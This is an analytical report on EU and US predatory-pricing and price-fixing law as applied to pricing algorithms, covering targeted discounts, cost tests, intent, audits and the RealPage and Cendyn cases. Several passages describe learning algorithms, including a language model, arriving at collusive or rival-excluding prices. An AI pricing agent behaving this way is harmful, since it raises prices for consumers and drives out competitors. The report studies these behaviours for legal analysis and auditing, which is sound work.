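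The usual standard in EU pricing cases is the as-efficient competitor, a hypothetical rival with the dominant firm's own costs. If this rival could match the price without a loss, the price is normally lawful. A firm usually doesn't know its rivals' costs, so basing the standard on its own costs lets it check whether its prices are legal.

The standard gives little protection to a newcomer that is not yet efficient. Suppose the dominant firm's average total cost is 9, a newcomer's is 10, and without the newcomer the dominant firm would charge 14. Buyers benefit from the newcomer even though its costs are higher. The dominant firm can drive it out by charging 9.50, then raise the price to 14. The European Commission accepts that a less efficient rival can hold prices down and takes this into account in some rebate cases, but in predation cases it still treats any price above the dominant firm's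 average total cost as safe.

### Innocent reasons for a price below cost

A dominant firm may justify a low price under EU law, but it must supply the evidence. The European Commission accepts, for example, that a firm may need to sell excess and obsolete stock below cost, as a grocer might with spoiling fruit. This justification is less convincing if the grocer keeps ordering more fruit than it can sell.

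A small newcomer rarely needs a defence for its launch offers, because it is not dominant and has little prospect of gaining monopoly power. An established firm launching a new service may need one, and whether it succeeds can depend on the period over which the authority measures costs. Suppose an internet provider spends 48 on signing up each subscriber and 6 a month on serving them, and charges 8 a month. After a year it has spent 120 on each subscriber and received 96. But if subscribers stay for four years, the sign-up cost averages 1 a month, and the price of 8 exceeds the full cost of 7. The Commission may spread costs over time like this. It may also consider both sides of a business together, so a social network that is free for its users need not be predatory if advertising revenue covers its costs.

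The two legal systems differ most clearly over matching a competitor's price. The Robinson-Patman Act, the American law on price discrimination under which Liggett sued, allows a seller to match a competitor's low price in good faith. The trial judge in the American Airlines case thought the same defence could apply under the Sherman Act, because American had matched but never undercut the low-cost airlines' fares. The Tenth Circuit left the question open. In the EU, a dominant firm cannot excuse a predatory price by showing that it only matched smaller competitors' prices.

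The EU rule prevents a high-cost firm from using its wealth to match a more efficient newcomer at a loss. In 1994 American estimated that the low-cost airline ValuJet spent 4.32 cents per seat-mile, compared with its own 8.54 cents. A fare that was profitable for ValuJet could therefore have been far below American's total cost. But the rule also lets a small firm undercut a dominant one, knowing that the dominant firm cannot safely follow it below cost, and this may weaken competition between them.

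A firm whose costs fall as it gains experience has a more complicated argument. Suppose a unit costs 6 to make today, but the experience of making it saves 2 in later production. Its real cost is then 4, so a price of 5 is profitable even if every rival stays in the market. The firm's accounts would still show a price below average variable cost. An American defendant could argue that the saving belongs in the "appropriate measure" of cost, which the Supreme Court has not defined.

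In the EU, the firm would have to prove that the savings were real, that it needed the low price to achieve them, that they outweighed any harm to competition and consumers, and that effective competition would survive. The last condition may be the hardest to meet in such a market, because each sale that gives the firm experience denies a rival the chance to gain it.

### One firm at three prices

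A hypothetical firm has 60% of a market that is hard to enter. Its average variable cost is 6 and its average total cost is 9. We assume it is dominant under EU law and has monopoly power under US law.

| Price | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Below cost on the usual measure, but unlawful only if recoupment is also likely | Treated as predatory unless the firm can justify it |
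| 7 | Usually lawful, unless the plaintiff can establish a different measure of cost | Unlawful if part of a plan to eliminate or reduce competition, unless the firm can justify it |
| 10 | Lawful | Not predatory |

Suppose the firm normally charges 10 and sells 100,000 units a month, for a profit of 100,000. If it cuts the price to 5 and its sales stay the same, it loses 400,000 a month. That is 500,000 a month worse than before, or 6 million over a year. If its rival then leaves and the firm can charge 12 without losing sales, it earns an extra 200,000 a month and needs 30 months to recover the money, before interest. If a new seller could enter a year after the price rise, the firm would recover only 2.4 million. A predatory pricing claim would then probably fail in the US, but the price of 5 would still be unlawful in the EU.

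At a price of 7, the firm loses 200,000 a month, which is less than the 300,000 in fixed costs it would lose by selling nothing. A temporary fall in demand could therefore explain the price. If an executive wrote in an email that the firm would charge 7 until its rival went bankrupt, the email could make the price unlawful in the EU. It would not be enough in the United States, because the price still covers average variable cost.

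An American plaintiff might have a better chance if the firm had opened a new production line to flood the market. Suppose this line makes 20,000 extra units a month at an avoidable cost of 8 each. The firm's overall average variable cost rises only to about 6.33, so a price of 7 still covers it, but the firm loses 1 on every unit from the new line. The Tenth Circuit's judgment does not rule out a claim based on those extra units, provided the firm's accounts show their cost clearly. In the EU, the Commission could also compare the price with the avoidable cost of 8, and would then not need the email.

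If the firm had only 30% of the market, it would probably not be dominant in the EU, and none of these prices would then break the rule. According to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Publishes Landmark Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses by Dominant Companies* (2026), dominance is generally unlikely below a 40% share, although the Commission does not rule it out.

If the firm charges 10, it is safe from a predation claim in both systems, even if a rival with costs of 11 has to leave and the price later rises to 14. Buyers might then have a claim for excessive pricing in the EU, but the price of 14 would be lawful in the United States.

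## Do the legal tests still work when an algorithm learned the price?

The legal tests still work when a seller's learning algorithm charges every customer the same price, because comparing a price with a cost does not depend on who or what chose the price. They work less well when the algorithm offers a below-cost price only to customers a rival might win, because the seller's average price can stay above cost. They work least well when they depend on a plan to eliminate a rival, because a seller that uses a learning algorithm may have no such plan, only a reward and a trained policy.

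### Three old objections to predation

American judges doubt predation claims partly because of three theoretical arguments: a predator sells more than its rivals and so loses more money, it cannot credibly threaten to keep selling at a loss, and rivals that leave can return once prices rise. Leslie (2023), in *Predatory Pricing Algorithms*, argues that pricing software undermines all three.

He answers the first argument by pointing to targeted price cuts. Suppose a firm has one million customers, who each buy one unit a month at a price of 12, and each unit costs the firm 10. A rival with the same unit cost could win 100,000 of these customers but not the other 900,000. If the firm left the contested customers to the rival, it would make a profit of 1.8 million a month from the rest. Instead it cuts its price to 7, either for everyone or only for the contested customers.

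| | 7 for everyone | 7 for contested customers only |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who pay less than cost | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Loss on those customers | 3 million | 0.3 million |
| Average price | 7.00 | 11.50 |
| Total profit per month | −3 million | 1.5 million |
| Profit given up per month | 4.8 million | 0.3 million |
| Time needed to recover one month's sacrifice | 24 months | 1.5 months |

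The last row assumes the rival leaves and the firm then sells to everyone at 12. It would earn 2 million a month, 200,000 more than if it had let the rival keep the contested customers. Targeting makes the low price much cheaper to sustain, and the firm stays profitable throughout.

To target its discounts, the firm has to know which customers might leave. Cheng and Nowag (2023), in *Algorithmic Predation and Exclusion*, illustrate how software can identify them with an Uber program called Hell. Uber collected data on drivers available through its competitor Lyft and matched it with its own records to identify people who drove for both. It sent these drivers more passengers and offered them bonuses for completing a certain number of rides a week. Without similar data, a competitor would have had to raise pay for all its drivers to keep them. The program targeted drivers rather than passengers,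 and people designed the strategy, so it is evidence that targeting is feasible but not that software can learn predation.

Leslie answers the second argument by saying that algorithms can commit to predation in ways that people cannot. In the chain-store example, an ordinary store would not fight in the last town, where a fight costs it money and deters nobody. But if the store used software that always fought, and the entrant knew this, the entrant would stay out. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms Consumer Harm and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues more generally that pricing software commits a firm to a strategy, because the firm writes the rules in advance and uses them for many price changes.

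This argument applies better to sellers whose software follows fixed rules than to those whose software keeps learning. Learning software lowers its estimate of a price's value when that price loses money, so it may stop charging that price if a rival holds out. The owner can also switch the software off. A commitment deters rivals only if they know about it and do not expect the owner to intervene.

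On the third argument, Leslie points to new ways of recouping losses, including algorithmic lock-in and price manipulation. Cheng and Nowag add that a firm could limit price increases to customers who are unlikely to leave, which gives newcomers less reason to enter. If a rival returned, the software could immediately restore the discount for customers the rival was trying to win.

But a firm that can identify loyal customers should already be charging them as much as they will pay. Cheng and Nowag reply that a rival's exit can make these customers more dependent on the firm, for example because a network becomes more useful as more people join it. Without such an effect, higher prices for loyal customers are not a gain from predation. In the example, the whole gain of 200,000 comes from the contested customers.

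### How realistic is targeted predation?

Cheng and Nowag accept that prices tailored to each person are still more a possibility than a common practice. Their argument requires only a rough division between customers who might leave and those who will not, but customers can make even that difficult. They cite legal scholar Michal Gal, who argues that a public backlash and countermeasures by customers could discourage such pricing. If 200,000 loyal customers in the example learned to look disloyal and also got the price of 7, the firm's monthly sacrifice would rise from 0.3 million to 1.3 million.

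Rivals can use targeting too. The firm earns 2 on each loyal customer, so a rival that could identify some of them might win them over with a special offer of 11 and still earn 1 on each. This would reduce the income that funds the firm's price war. Whether a rival can do this depends largely on who has the data, and an established firm has purchase histories that a newcomer lacks.

Others emphasise benefits that a stricter law might put at risk. The Regulatory Review's *Antitrust and Algorithmic Pricing* summarises Porat's argument that charging customers different prices does not inherently reduce competition, but that antitrust law should intervene when a firm combines this practice with predatory pricing. PYMNTS's *Between Efficiency and Illegality* argues that automated pricing saves labour, which may lower prices. A firm that feared a lawsuit over every targeted discount might also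 stop offering discounts that only match a competitor's price.

These objections suggest that targeted predation would be profitable less often, but they do not show that a predator must lose money on most of its customers. A court could no longer dismiss a claim on that assumption without examining which customers the firm offered its low prices to.

### Whose sales should the cost test count?

Averaging the price over all customers would hide even the most extreme targeting. If the firm gave its product away to the contested customers, its average price would still be 10.80, above its cost of 10.

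Cheng and Nowag would count only the customers who received the price cut, and compare what those customers paid with the cost of supplying them. Einer Elhauge, a law professor whose work they discuss, similarly focuses on the cost of the output that replaces the rival's sales. In the example, both approaches compare a price of 7 with a cost of 10, so the price is below cost.

Pricing software can record every offer, so the revenue from these customers should be easy to establish. The cost of serving them may be harder to isolate, as it was for American Airlines' added flights. The result may also depend on whether a court counts the cost of the software. If the software costs 50,000 a month to run, it adds 0.50 to the cost of serving each contested customer, which could put a price of 10.30 below cost instead of above it. Cheng and Nowag suggest that average avoidable cost would probably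 exclude this expense, because the firm would have paid for the software and data regardless of the price cuts.

A court can also err by counting too few sales. If it looked at one customer at a time, a shop that sent a generous voucher to a lapsed customer would count as selling below cost. An accuser should therefore have to show that the discounted sales together matter to the rival. In the example they clearly do, because the rival could win only the 100,000 contested customers. Investigators also have to decide when the predation started and ended, which is difficult if the software moves its prices above and below cost from day to day.

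The same problem arises with rebates. Suppose a shop needs 100 units and has to buy 80 from the dominant firm because its own customers insist on the brand. The firm charges 12 a unit but takes 10% off the whole order if the shop buys all 100 from it. The shop then pays 1,080 for 100 units instead of 960 for 80, so the last 20 cost it only 6 each. A rival would have to charge less than 6 to win them, although the average price is 10.80. The European Commission's 2009 guidance dealt with this by looking at the price of the "contestable" part of a customer's demand. Software could produce the same result by discounting only those 20 units, and could do so for thousands of customers without negotiating with each one.

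Targeting can make tying (forcing customers to buy two products together) profitable. Suppose a firm earns 10 on each sale of product A and 3 on each sale of product B, which customers usually buy elsewhere. If it refused to sell A without B, 60 of its 100 customers would accept and 40 would leave. It would gain 180 on B and lose 400 on A. If software could identify the 60, the firm could impose the condition only on them and gain 180 without losing any customers. Cheng and Nowag conclude that firms could profit from tying with less market power than they needed before. Cheng develops this argument further in *Tying in the age of algorithms*.

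The firm could instead offer the other 40 customers a discounted bundle. Say A costs 10 to make and sells for 20, B costs 5 to make, and the bundle sells for 22. These customers then pay only 2 extra for B. The bundle's price covers the combined cost of 15, but a rival that sells only B, and also makes it for 5, would have to sell at a loss to match the offer.

### Recoupment when the firm never makes a loss

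In the United States, a plaintiff must also show that the firm was likely to recoup its losses. In the targeted pricing example, the firm earns 1.5 million a month while driving out its rival. If a court defines loss as a loss across the whole business, the firm has no loss to recoup and the claim fails. Cheng and Nowag read the American cases as leaning towards this definition.

The alternative is to compare the firm's profit with what it would otherwise have earned. For the economist Steven Salop, the benchmark is a market in which the newcomer has enough money to survive a price war. The firm would earn 1.8 million a month in such a market, so it gives up 0.3 million a month. The 2 million it earned before the newcomer arrived would be the wrong benchmark, because new competition reduces a firm's profit even if the firm does nothing unlawful.

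The size of the sacrifice depends on the benchmark, as an example from Cheng and Nowag shows. A firm charges 70 loyal customers 100 each and 30 others 20 each. Each unit costs it 50, so it earns 2,600. Cheng and Nowag assume it would have earned 2,800 by sharing the market with the newcomer, which makes the sacrifice 200. But if the firm can keep charging its loyal customers 100, it could earn 3,500 by not selling to the other 30. On that benchmark the sacrifice is 900, which is much harder to recoup.

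They would prefer to drop the recoupment requirement, which has no counterpart in EU law, partly because targeting separates the customers who get the low price from those who later pay more, so comparing total gains and losses does not show who was harmed. An article summarised in the *Antitrust Chronicle*'s issue on predatory pricing (2022) also argues for dropping the requirement, as long as the accuser shows that the price was below cost and had no justification. According to the article, this would create less uncertainty than a test based on whether a price cut is likely to lead to monopoly.

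Without the requirement, however, the firm that charges 7 could be liable even if its rival survived and no customer ever paid more than 12.

### Driving out a rival without selling at a loss

Even if a price-cost test counts the right customers, it cannot detect predation when every price is above cost. In the Munich experiments, a low-cost seller learned to exclude less efficient rivals while always covering its unit cost. *Algorithmic Predation* defines predatory pricing broadly enough to include prices above cost that rivals cannot sustain. American law would allow the seller's pricing, and EU law would not treat it as predatory as long as the price also covered average total cost.

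A small fixed cost could change the answer in Europe. In the example worked by hand earlier, the low-cost firm charged 0.55 and had a unit cost of 0.51. Suppose it also pays 0.05 in rent each period. It sells 0.45 units in the first period, so its average total cost is about 0.62. The software behaves as before, but its price is now between the two benchmarks, so the case depends on intent. The price is unlawful if it is part of a plan to eliminate a competitor.

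Economic tests based on sacrificed profit could catch some exclusionary prices that are above cost. Elhauge objects that counting forgone profit as a cost would turn the ban on predation into a duty to maximise profit. The objection is serious for learning sellers, because those that give weight to future profit (a discount factor above zero) can give up profit today for many ordinary reasons, such as gaining customers who will return.

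Targeting also makes it less clear what an as-efficient competitor is. A rival may make the product just as cheaply but not know which customers are about to leave, so to match a targeted price of 7 it would have to offer 7 to everyone. Cheng and Nowag ask whether the hypothetical competitor should have the dominant firm's data and software. If so, the test may protect nobody, because a newcomer may never be able to collect comparable data. If not, the law may penalise a firm for being good at understanding its customers. How the firm obtained the data could matter. Cheng and Nowag think that Uber's collection of data from Lyft's app was probably illegal in some places.

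### What can a "plan" mean for a trained policy?

Cheng and Nowag regard the predatory intent as obvious when people write a rule that tells software to sell at a loss until a competitor closes. They argue that learning software told only to maximise profit would sell below cost only if it predicted that it would recoup the loss, and that in this sense it "intends" predation.

An algorithm's below-cost price does not by itself show a plan to eliminate a competitor. The software may sell below cost because its designers rewarded revenue, because early customers tend to stay for years, or because it has not finished learning. It may also be experimenting, since Cheng and Nowag acknowledge that learning algorithms try prices other than those they estimate to be the most profitable. Only a policy that sets a low price because profits rise after a rival leaves resembles a plan to eliminate a competitor.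 Even then, a court would have to decide whether to attribute the policy to the firm, a question that Cheng and Nowag leave open.

The designers' choices are the most direct evidence of what the people involved intended. Rewarding the algorithm whenever a competitor closed would be as revealing as a manager's memo about driving out rivals. Rewarding it for market share would be weaker evidence, since a firm can want more customers without wanting to eliminate competitors. Giving it estimates of rivals' cash reserves would be suspicious if their only use was to predict how long those rivals could survive. A high discount factor would prove little, because most firms care about future profit.

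Training logs can show what the designers knew. Suppose a firm tested two pricing policies in a simulator, and both earned the same over a year, but rivals closed much more often under the second. If the team saw this and chose the second policy, the firm would have to explain why, but if nobody looked at the closures, the log would show only what the software did.

If a language model set the price, investigators can also read its instructions and reasoning. An instruction to keep prices low until a named rival closes is evidence that a person planned to drive the rival out, whereas an instruction to maximise profit over the year is not. If the model writes that it will raise prices once the rival has gone, researchers can test whether that passage affected the price by replacing it, as Fish and colleagues did with reasoning about price wars. The test would not show whether anyone at the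 firm had read the passage.

A firm can be linked to a pricing policy that nobody planned if it keeps using the software after learning what the policy does. Suppose an analyst reports in March that the software is selling to contested customers at 7, and that these sales will pay off only if the rival closes. If managers leave the software running until the rival closes in June, a European authority could argue that they adopted the strategy. Knowing only that a rival was losing customers should not be enough to show this, because every successful competitor knows that.

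Schwartz (2026) suggests a way to avoid the search for intent when algorithms collude by accident. Firms that use pricing algorithms would have a duty of care for how easily their systems can be drawn into collusion. A similar duty for predation might require a firm to test its software before using it, or to stop it from pricing below average variable cost without approval. The law could then hold a careless firm responsible even if it had no predatory plan. But a strict duty might lead cautious firms to set their minimum prices well above cost, which would weaken ordinary competition.

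### When experiments look like predation

A pricing algorithm that learns by trying prices at random will sometimes price below cost for no strategic reason. Suppose the unit cost is 10 and the algorithm can choose any whole-number price from 5 to 15. Five of those 11 prices are below cost, so if 1% of its choices are random, it will price below cost about 45 times in every 10,000 choices, even if it never otherwise does so. Nobody is likely to mistake these prices for a predatory campaign if each lasts a few minutes.

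The risk is greater if each price lasts a long time, and early in training, when most choices are random. A seller that picked a new random price every week would have a 9% chance of charging less than cost for any given three weeks in a row. If the seller were large, a small rival might not survive. The software could then record higher profits after the rival's exit and raise its estimates of how profitable low prices are, so it could learn a predatory strategy from a random experiment.

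Random prices should be too high about as often as they are too low, and should not depend on whether a rival is present. An investigator can check both in the logs. If the firm kept the program's random seed (the number that determines its random choices), the investigator can reproduce the choices and see whether the firm mislabelled a deliberate price cut as an experiment. A firm can avoid most of the problem by training the program in a simulator or by limiting live experiments to prices that cover its costs.

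### Comparing profits and removing the exit

Investigators who know a firm's costs can compare the profit it sacrificed with the profit it recouped. In the targeted example, six months of predation cost the firm 1.8 million, which it needs nine months at the higher price to recover, ignoring interest. If a new rival arrives after five months, the firm recovers only 1 million. That shortfall does not prove that the strategy was innocent, since the software may have failed to predict the new rival.

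A Q-learning seller's table can show more directly what the seller's estimates were at the time. Suppose the seller chooses each month between serving the contested customers at 7, which earns 1.5 million that month, and leaving them to the rival, which earns 1.8 million. If training has settled and the table's entry for charging 7 is higher, the estimated discounted future profit from that option must be at least 0.3 million higher. But the entry is a single number, so it does not show whether the extra profit comes from the rival's exit or from customers who stay out of habit.

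Investigators can separate these explanations by retraining the software in a simulated market where rivals cannot leave but everything else is the same. Because training involves chance, they would have to repeat it many times, both with exit possible and with it ruled out. If the software learned to price below cost in 80 of 100 runs where rivals could leave and 10 of 100 where they could not, the possibility of exit would explain most of the below-cost pricing.

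The software has to learn again in a market where rivals cannot leave. Rerunning the finished policy in that market is not enough, because a policy that does not observe whether rivals can leave will charge the same prices as before, even if it learned them because rivals left.

The result is only as reliable as the simulated market. If the software learned from live sales, nobody can rerun those sales to see how customers and competitors would have reacted to different prices, and the firm may not have kept earlier versions of the policy. The firm and its accuser would also probably propose different simulators. If a low-cost seller learned the same price whether or not its rival could leave, the comparison would show no predation even though the rival went out of business.

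### Statistical audits

Auditors may be able to test a pricing algorithm without looking inside the software. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose a statistical test for collusion that a regulator can apply to data the seller's own algorithm collects. The test is based on regret, the extra profit a seller could have earned by consistently replacing one of its prices with another. An algorithm that responds well to market conditions has little regret and passes, while one that has settled on high prices with a rival fails because it would have earned more by undercutting.

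*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) makes the test easier to use. The earlier version required the algorithm to give every possible price some chance of being chosen, which forces a seller to keep trying unprofitable prices. The new version drops this requirement, but the seller still has to record the probability with which it chose each price.

The same idea could help to detect predation. A firm that charges contested customers 7 when its cost is 10 loses 3 on each of them. It could have avoided that loss by charging 12 and letting them leave. The avoidable loss counts as regret, so the firm could fail the test. A failure would not show why the price was low, which might be because of poor software or an investment in future customers. And a price that was the most profitable at the time would pass, even if it drove out a rival.

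The auditor also needs to know something about the seller's costs. In the duopoly used earlier, each unit costs 1 and both sellers charge 5.50 when they collude. A seller with a unit cost of 3.25 would also find 5.50 its best price if its rival charged 5.50. An auditor who knew the demand formula but not the cost could therefore mistake a colluding seller for an honest one with higher costs. The refined study's experiments confirm that a regulator who knows very little about costs may fail to detect prices above the competitive level.

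Deep price cuts would be easier to recognise than small ones. When one of the two sellers charges 1.50 and its rival charges 3.38, the low price would maximise the seller's current profit only if its unit cost were negative, which the auditor could rule out without seeing the accounts. A smaller cut, to 3.60 against a rival's 4, would look like ordinary pricing by a seller with a unit cost of 0.20.

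## What have courts decided about pricing algorithms?

No court has yet ruled on a pricing strategy that software learned by itself. Most rulings about pricing algorithms concern whether people at competing firms agreed on prices and used software to carry out the agreement. Judges have found it harder to decide whether rivals that license the same software have agreed to anything. The cases closest to algorithmic predation were brought against Uber, but they did not depend on how its software set fares.

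A high price is generally lawful in the United States, so customers who think that software raised a price usually have to sue under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers only "concerted action". The Third Circuit explained in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026) that they must show something like a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". In the EU, Article 101 requires an agreement, a decision by an association of firms, or a concerted practice, in which firms knowingly cooperate without a full agreement. Watching and matching competitors' prices does not by itself break either law.

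Conspirators rarely write their agreements down, so American courts accept indirect evidence. Plaintiffs must show that the firms behaved alike and add facts that make an agreement plausible, such as a firm doing something that is profitable only if its rivals do it too.

Many software cases allege a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy. The Middle District of Tennessee's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)* (2023) illustrates the idea with a fisherman, the hub, who supplies five fish markets, the spokes, under separate contracts. The arrangement becomes a price-fixing conspiracy if the markets also have an understanding with each other that they will all sell his trout at 5% above the market price. Lawyers call this understanding the rim of the wheel.

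Most of the American rulings below came before the courts had heard any evidence, when judges still assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true.

### Sellers who agreed first

David Topkins sold posters on Amazon's marketplace. In 2013 he and other sellers agreed on the prices of certain posters and adopted pricing algorithms to coordinate their price changes. Topkins wrote code that set his prices according to the agreement. In 2015 he agreed to plead guilty to price-fixing and pay a $20,000 fine.

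The law was simple to apply because the sellers had made an agreement before the software set any prices. The software made the agreement easier to keep, because a person updating hundreds of prices by hand would make mistakes that the other sellers might take for cheating.

In *Eturas*, decided by the EU Court of Justice in January 2016, the travel agencies shared a Lithuanian online booking system but had not negotiated with each other. In 2009 the system's administrator sent them a message through it announcing a 3% cap on online discounts. The software then applied the cap, and an agency that wanted to offer a larger discount had to take extra technical steps. Lithuania's competition authority fined the system's owner and 30 agencies, some of which said they had never read the message.

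The Court held that a national court could presume that an agency took part in a concerted practice if the agency knew about the message and did nothing. The agency could avoid this presumption by publicly distancing itself, reporting the cap to the authorities, or offering other evidence, such as a record of regularly giving larger discounts. Proof that the administrator had sent the message was not enough to show that an agency knew about it.

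An agency could therefore be liable for a restriction that someone else had programmed, but only if its staff knew about the plan and went along with it.

### RealPage and the landlords' data

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents. By the end of 2022, landlords were using it to price more than four million American apartments. Renters sued RealPage and many of its customers, alleging that the landlords supplied confidential data on rents and vacancies and that the software combined this data to recommend rents to all of them.

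The renters also alleged that landlords accepted 80–90% of the recommendations. RealPage's pricing advisers challenged landlords who deviated from them, and from late 2019 the company tracked which employees asked for exceptions. If nine landlords in an area raised their rents and a tenth did not, the tenth could take tenants from the others.

In December 2023 Waverly Crenshaw, a federal judge in Tennessee, let the main case proceed but dismissed a separate complaint about student housing. He found graphs of rising rents unpersuasive because rents had also risen before the alleged conspiracy began. He gave more weight to the renters' allegation that RealPage's customers now put higher rents ahead of filling apartments, whereas landlords had traditionally cut rents to fill empty units. In Atlanta, according to the renters' statistical analysis, vacancy rates explained 83% of the variation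 in rents between 2011 and 2016, but only 19.3% between 2016 and 2022.

The evidence Crenshaw found most persuasive was that each landlord gave RealPage its confidential data knowing that competitors did the same. He reasoned that a landlord would help its competitors this way only if it expected their data in return. Bisnow's *Judge Rejects RealPage’s Motion To Dismiss Rent-Fixing Lawsuit* reports that he called the software a "melting pot" of confidential information.

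But a landlord might share its data just to get better forecasts, without agreeing on prices. The Third Circuit cites research by economists Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, who found that better forecasts can make firms more tempted to undercut each other when demand is strong. Crenshaw had to decide only whether an agreement was plausible. He also chose to judge the landlords' conduct under the "rule of reason", which weighs harm to competition against any benefits. Courts normally condemn price-fixing without this step.

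The case has mostly ended in settlements. In October 2026 the court approved 37 of them, covering 41 defendants and worth about $360 million, according to *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*, a page by Hausfeld, one of the renters' law firms. Robins Kaplan's *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action* says the case continues against other defendants.

### What RealPage may still do

The US Department of Justice sued RealPage separately in August 2024 and later added six landlords as defendants. It objected to the shared data and to features that it said pushed competitors' rents up together. RealPage settled in November 2025 without a trial and without admitting anything (Justice Department, *Proposed Final Judgment*, 2025). Dixon (2026) reported in May, in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, that a judge had approved the deal.

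The settlement sets different rules for running the software and for training it. When recommending a rent for an empty apartment, the software may use the landlord's own records and rents advertised for other buildings, but generally not the rents that other landlords' tenants have agreed to pay. In training, the software may learn from other landlords' leases how likely tenants are to renew at a given rent, if the data are at least 12 months old and the leases have ended. It may not learn about differences between areas smaller than a state.

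As an exception, if a landlord lacks two years of suitable data, the software may fill the gap with another owner's data. That data must come from a different metropolitan area, and the software may not use the same data for competing buildings.

Under other terms, RealPage may not discourage landlords from rejecting a recommended rent or pay them to accept one. If a landlord limits how far the recommended rent can rise in a day, the same percentage limit must apply to cuts. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), a monitor will check compliance for three years, a period the government can extend by up to 18 months.

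These rules would not stop software from learning to keep prices high without an agreement. The Q-learning algorithms that Calvano and colleagues studied used only each other's latest prices, and RealPage may still use rents that anyone can look up.

Several of the landlords have also reached settlements with the government. A judge approved Greystar's in March (Fowler, 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*). The government proposed a settlement with Willow Bridge in July, which the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explains.

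### Yardi

Renters brought a similar case in Seattle against a group of landlords and Yardi, another supplier of rent-setting software. In March 2024 the US Department of Justice told the court that how judges treat algorithms in price-fixing cases had "tremendous practical importance".

That December, Judge Robert Lasnik let the claim proceed. Unlike Crenshaw, he held that the alleged agreement would be unlawful in itself, so the renters would not have to prove that it harmed competition. The same kind of claim can therefore be much easier to win in one court than in another.

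A California state court ruled for Yardi in a separate case in October 2025. The claim failed because evidence about the software showed that Yardi did not use one landlord's confidential data to recommend rents to another. In Tennessee, the pooling of such data had helped the renters' claims survive.

### The same hotel software in two cities

Two federal appeals courts have considered hotel-pricing software from Cendyn. The first case concerned Las Vegas Strip hotels that began using the software at different times between 2004 and 2014. The software recommended room rates, which the hotels could reject. Cendyn said in its marketing that customers accepted 90% of its recommendations. Guests sued, but did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another.

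The guests first claimed that the hotels had agreed with each other to follow the software. A trial judge dismissed this claim, and the guests dropped it on appeal. So in August 2025, in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, the Ninth Circuit considered only whether the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn, taken together, unlawfully restrained trade.

The court held that the hotels' licences for Cendyn's software did not restrain competition, because they left each hotel free to set its own rates and did not reduce its incentive to compete. It compared Cendyn to a market research firm. If several hotels learn from the same firm that guests like to sleep late, they may all start charging for a later check-out, but they still compete for guests.

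The comparison to a report about sleeping habits is weaker for software that reacts to competitors' prices, because a report does not respond when a rival cuts its rates. Cendyn's software could take competitors' public prices into account. In Brown and MacKay's model, a rival gains less from cutting its price when the software responds quickly enough. But that effect does not require an agreement, so it would not by itself have been enough for the guests to win.

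The Ninth Circuit judges said the result might differ if Cendyn had shared hotels' confidential information, and that hotels could still break the law by agreeing to follow optional recommendations. They also left open whether a firm restrains trade by giving an outside company binding control over its prices. The ruling is therefore narrower than the American Antitrust Institute suggests in *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*, where it warns that the ruling would exempt shared pricing software from antitrust scrutiny. The US Supreme Court declined to review the case in April 2026.

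In the second case, guests sued casino-hotels in Atlantic City that used Cendyn's software. They alleged that the software analysed each hotel's confidential data "along with" its competitors' data. They also alleged that the hotels accepted 90% of its recommendations, and that Cendyn scored hotels on how often they overrode them. According to the guests, the hotels' occupancy fell by 8% between 2017 and 2019, while room revenue rose by about 22%.

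The trial judge dismissed the case in 2024, finding no allegation that Cendyn had pooled the data (Holland & Knight, 2026). On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit read the same complaint differently and reversed. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), this was the first time a federal appeals court let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss. The case now returns to the trial court.

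The Third Circuit held that the guests did not have to explain how Cendyn's private software worked before obtaining evidence from the company. The court also considered it irrelevant at this stage that the hotels could override the software's recommendations, because competitors can agree on prices without always keeping to them. The judges quoted a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission: if "a guy named Bob" is not allowed to collect competitors' confidential pricing plans and tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably isn't either.

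The court found it especially suspicious that the hotels had not cut their rates to fill empty rooms. Casino-hotels have an unusually strong reason to cut rates. If an average guest loses $150 in the casino and a room costs $30 to clean, the hotel gains $120 even if it gives an empty room away. The judges could think of no explanation for the high rates except collusion.

But each hotel may have decided independently that it could earn more from its rooms. According to a footnote in the court's opinion, casino income fell from about 72% of the industry's revenue in 2017 to about 55% in 2019, while the share from rooms rose from 11% to 19%. The Las Vegas guests described a similar change of strategy, and the Ninth Circuit saw nothing anticompetitive in a hotel pursuing profit.

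### What made the difference

| Case | Confidential data pooled? | How closely sellers followed the software | Sign of mutual commitment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topkins | Not an issue | Programmed to follow the agreement | Explicit agreement | Guilty plea |
| Eturas | Not an issue | Discounts limited to 3% by default | Agencies that knew of the cap did not object | Agencies presumed liable if they knew |
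| RealPage (renters) | Alleged | 80–90% of recommendations | Each landlord knew that rivals also supplied data | Main case proceeded, many defendants settled |
| Las Vegas hotels | Not alleged | 90%, according to Cendyn's marketing | Claim of an agreement dropped on appeal | Dismissed |
| Atlantic City hotels | Alleged | 90% | Each hotel allegedly knew that rivals supplied data and expected them not to undercut it | Dismissal reversed |

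A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* identifies pooled data as the important difference between the two hotel cases. The hotels' high rate of accepting recommended prices cannot have decided the cases, because the alleged rate was the same in both, and a hotel may follow good advice for its own reasons. Unlike public prices, pooled data can show a hotel that its competitor is almost full on Saturday, so it can raise its own rates with little fear of losing guests.

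The two appeals courts also answered different questions, so they disagree less than their results make it appear. The Ninth Circuit assumed that the hotels had no agreement with each other, while the Third Circuit had to decide whether the guests had plausibly alleged one.

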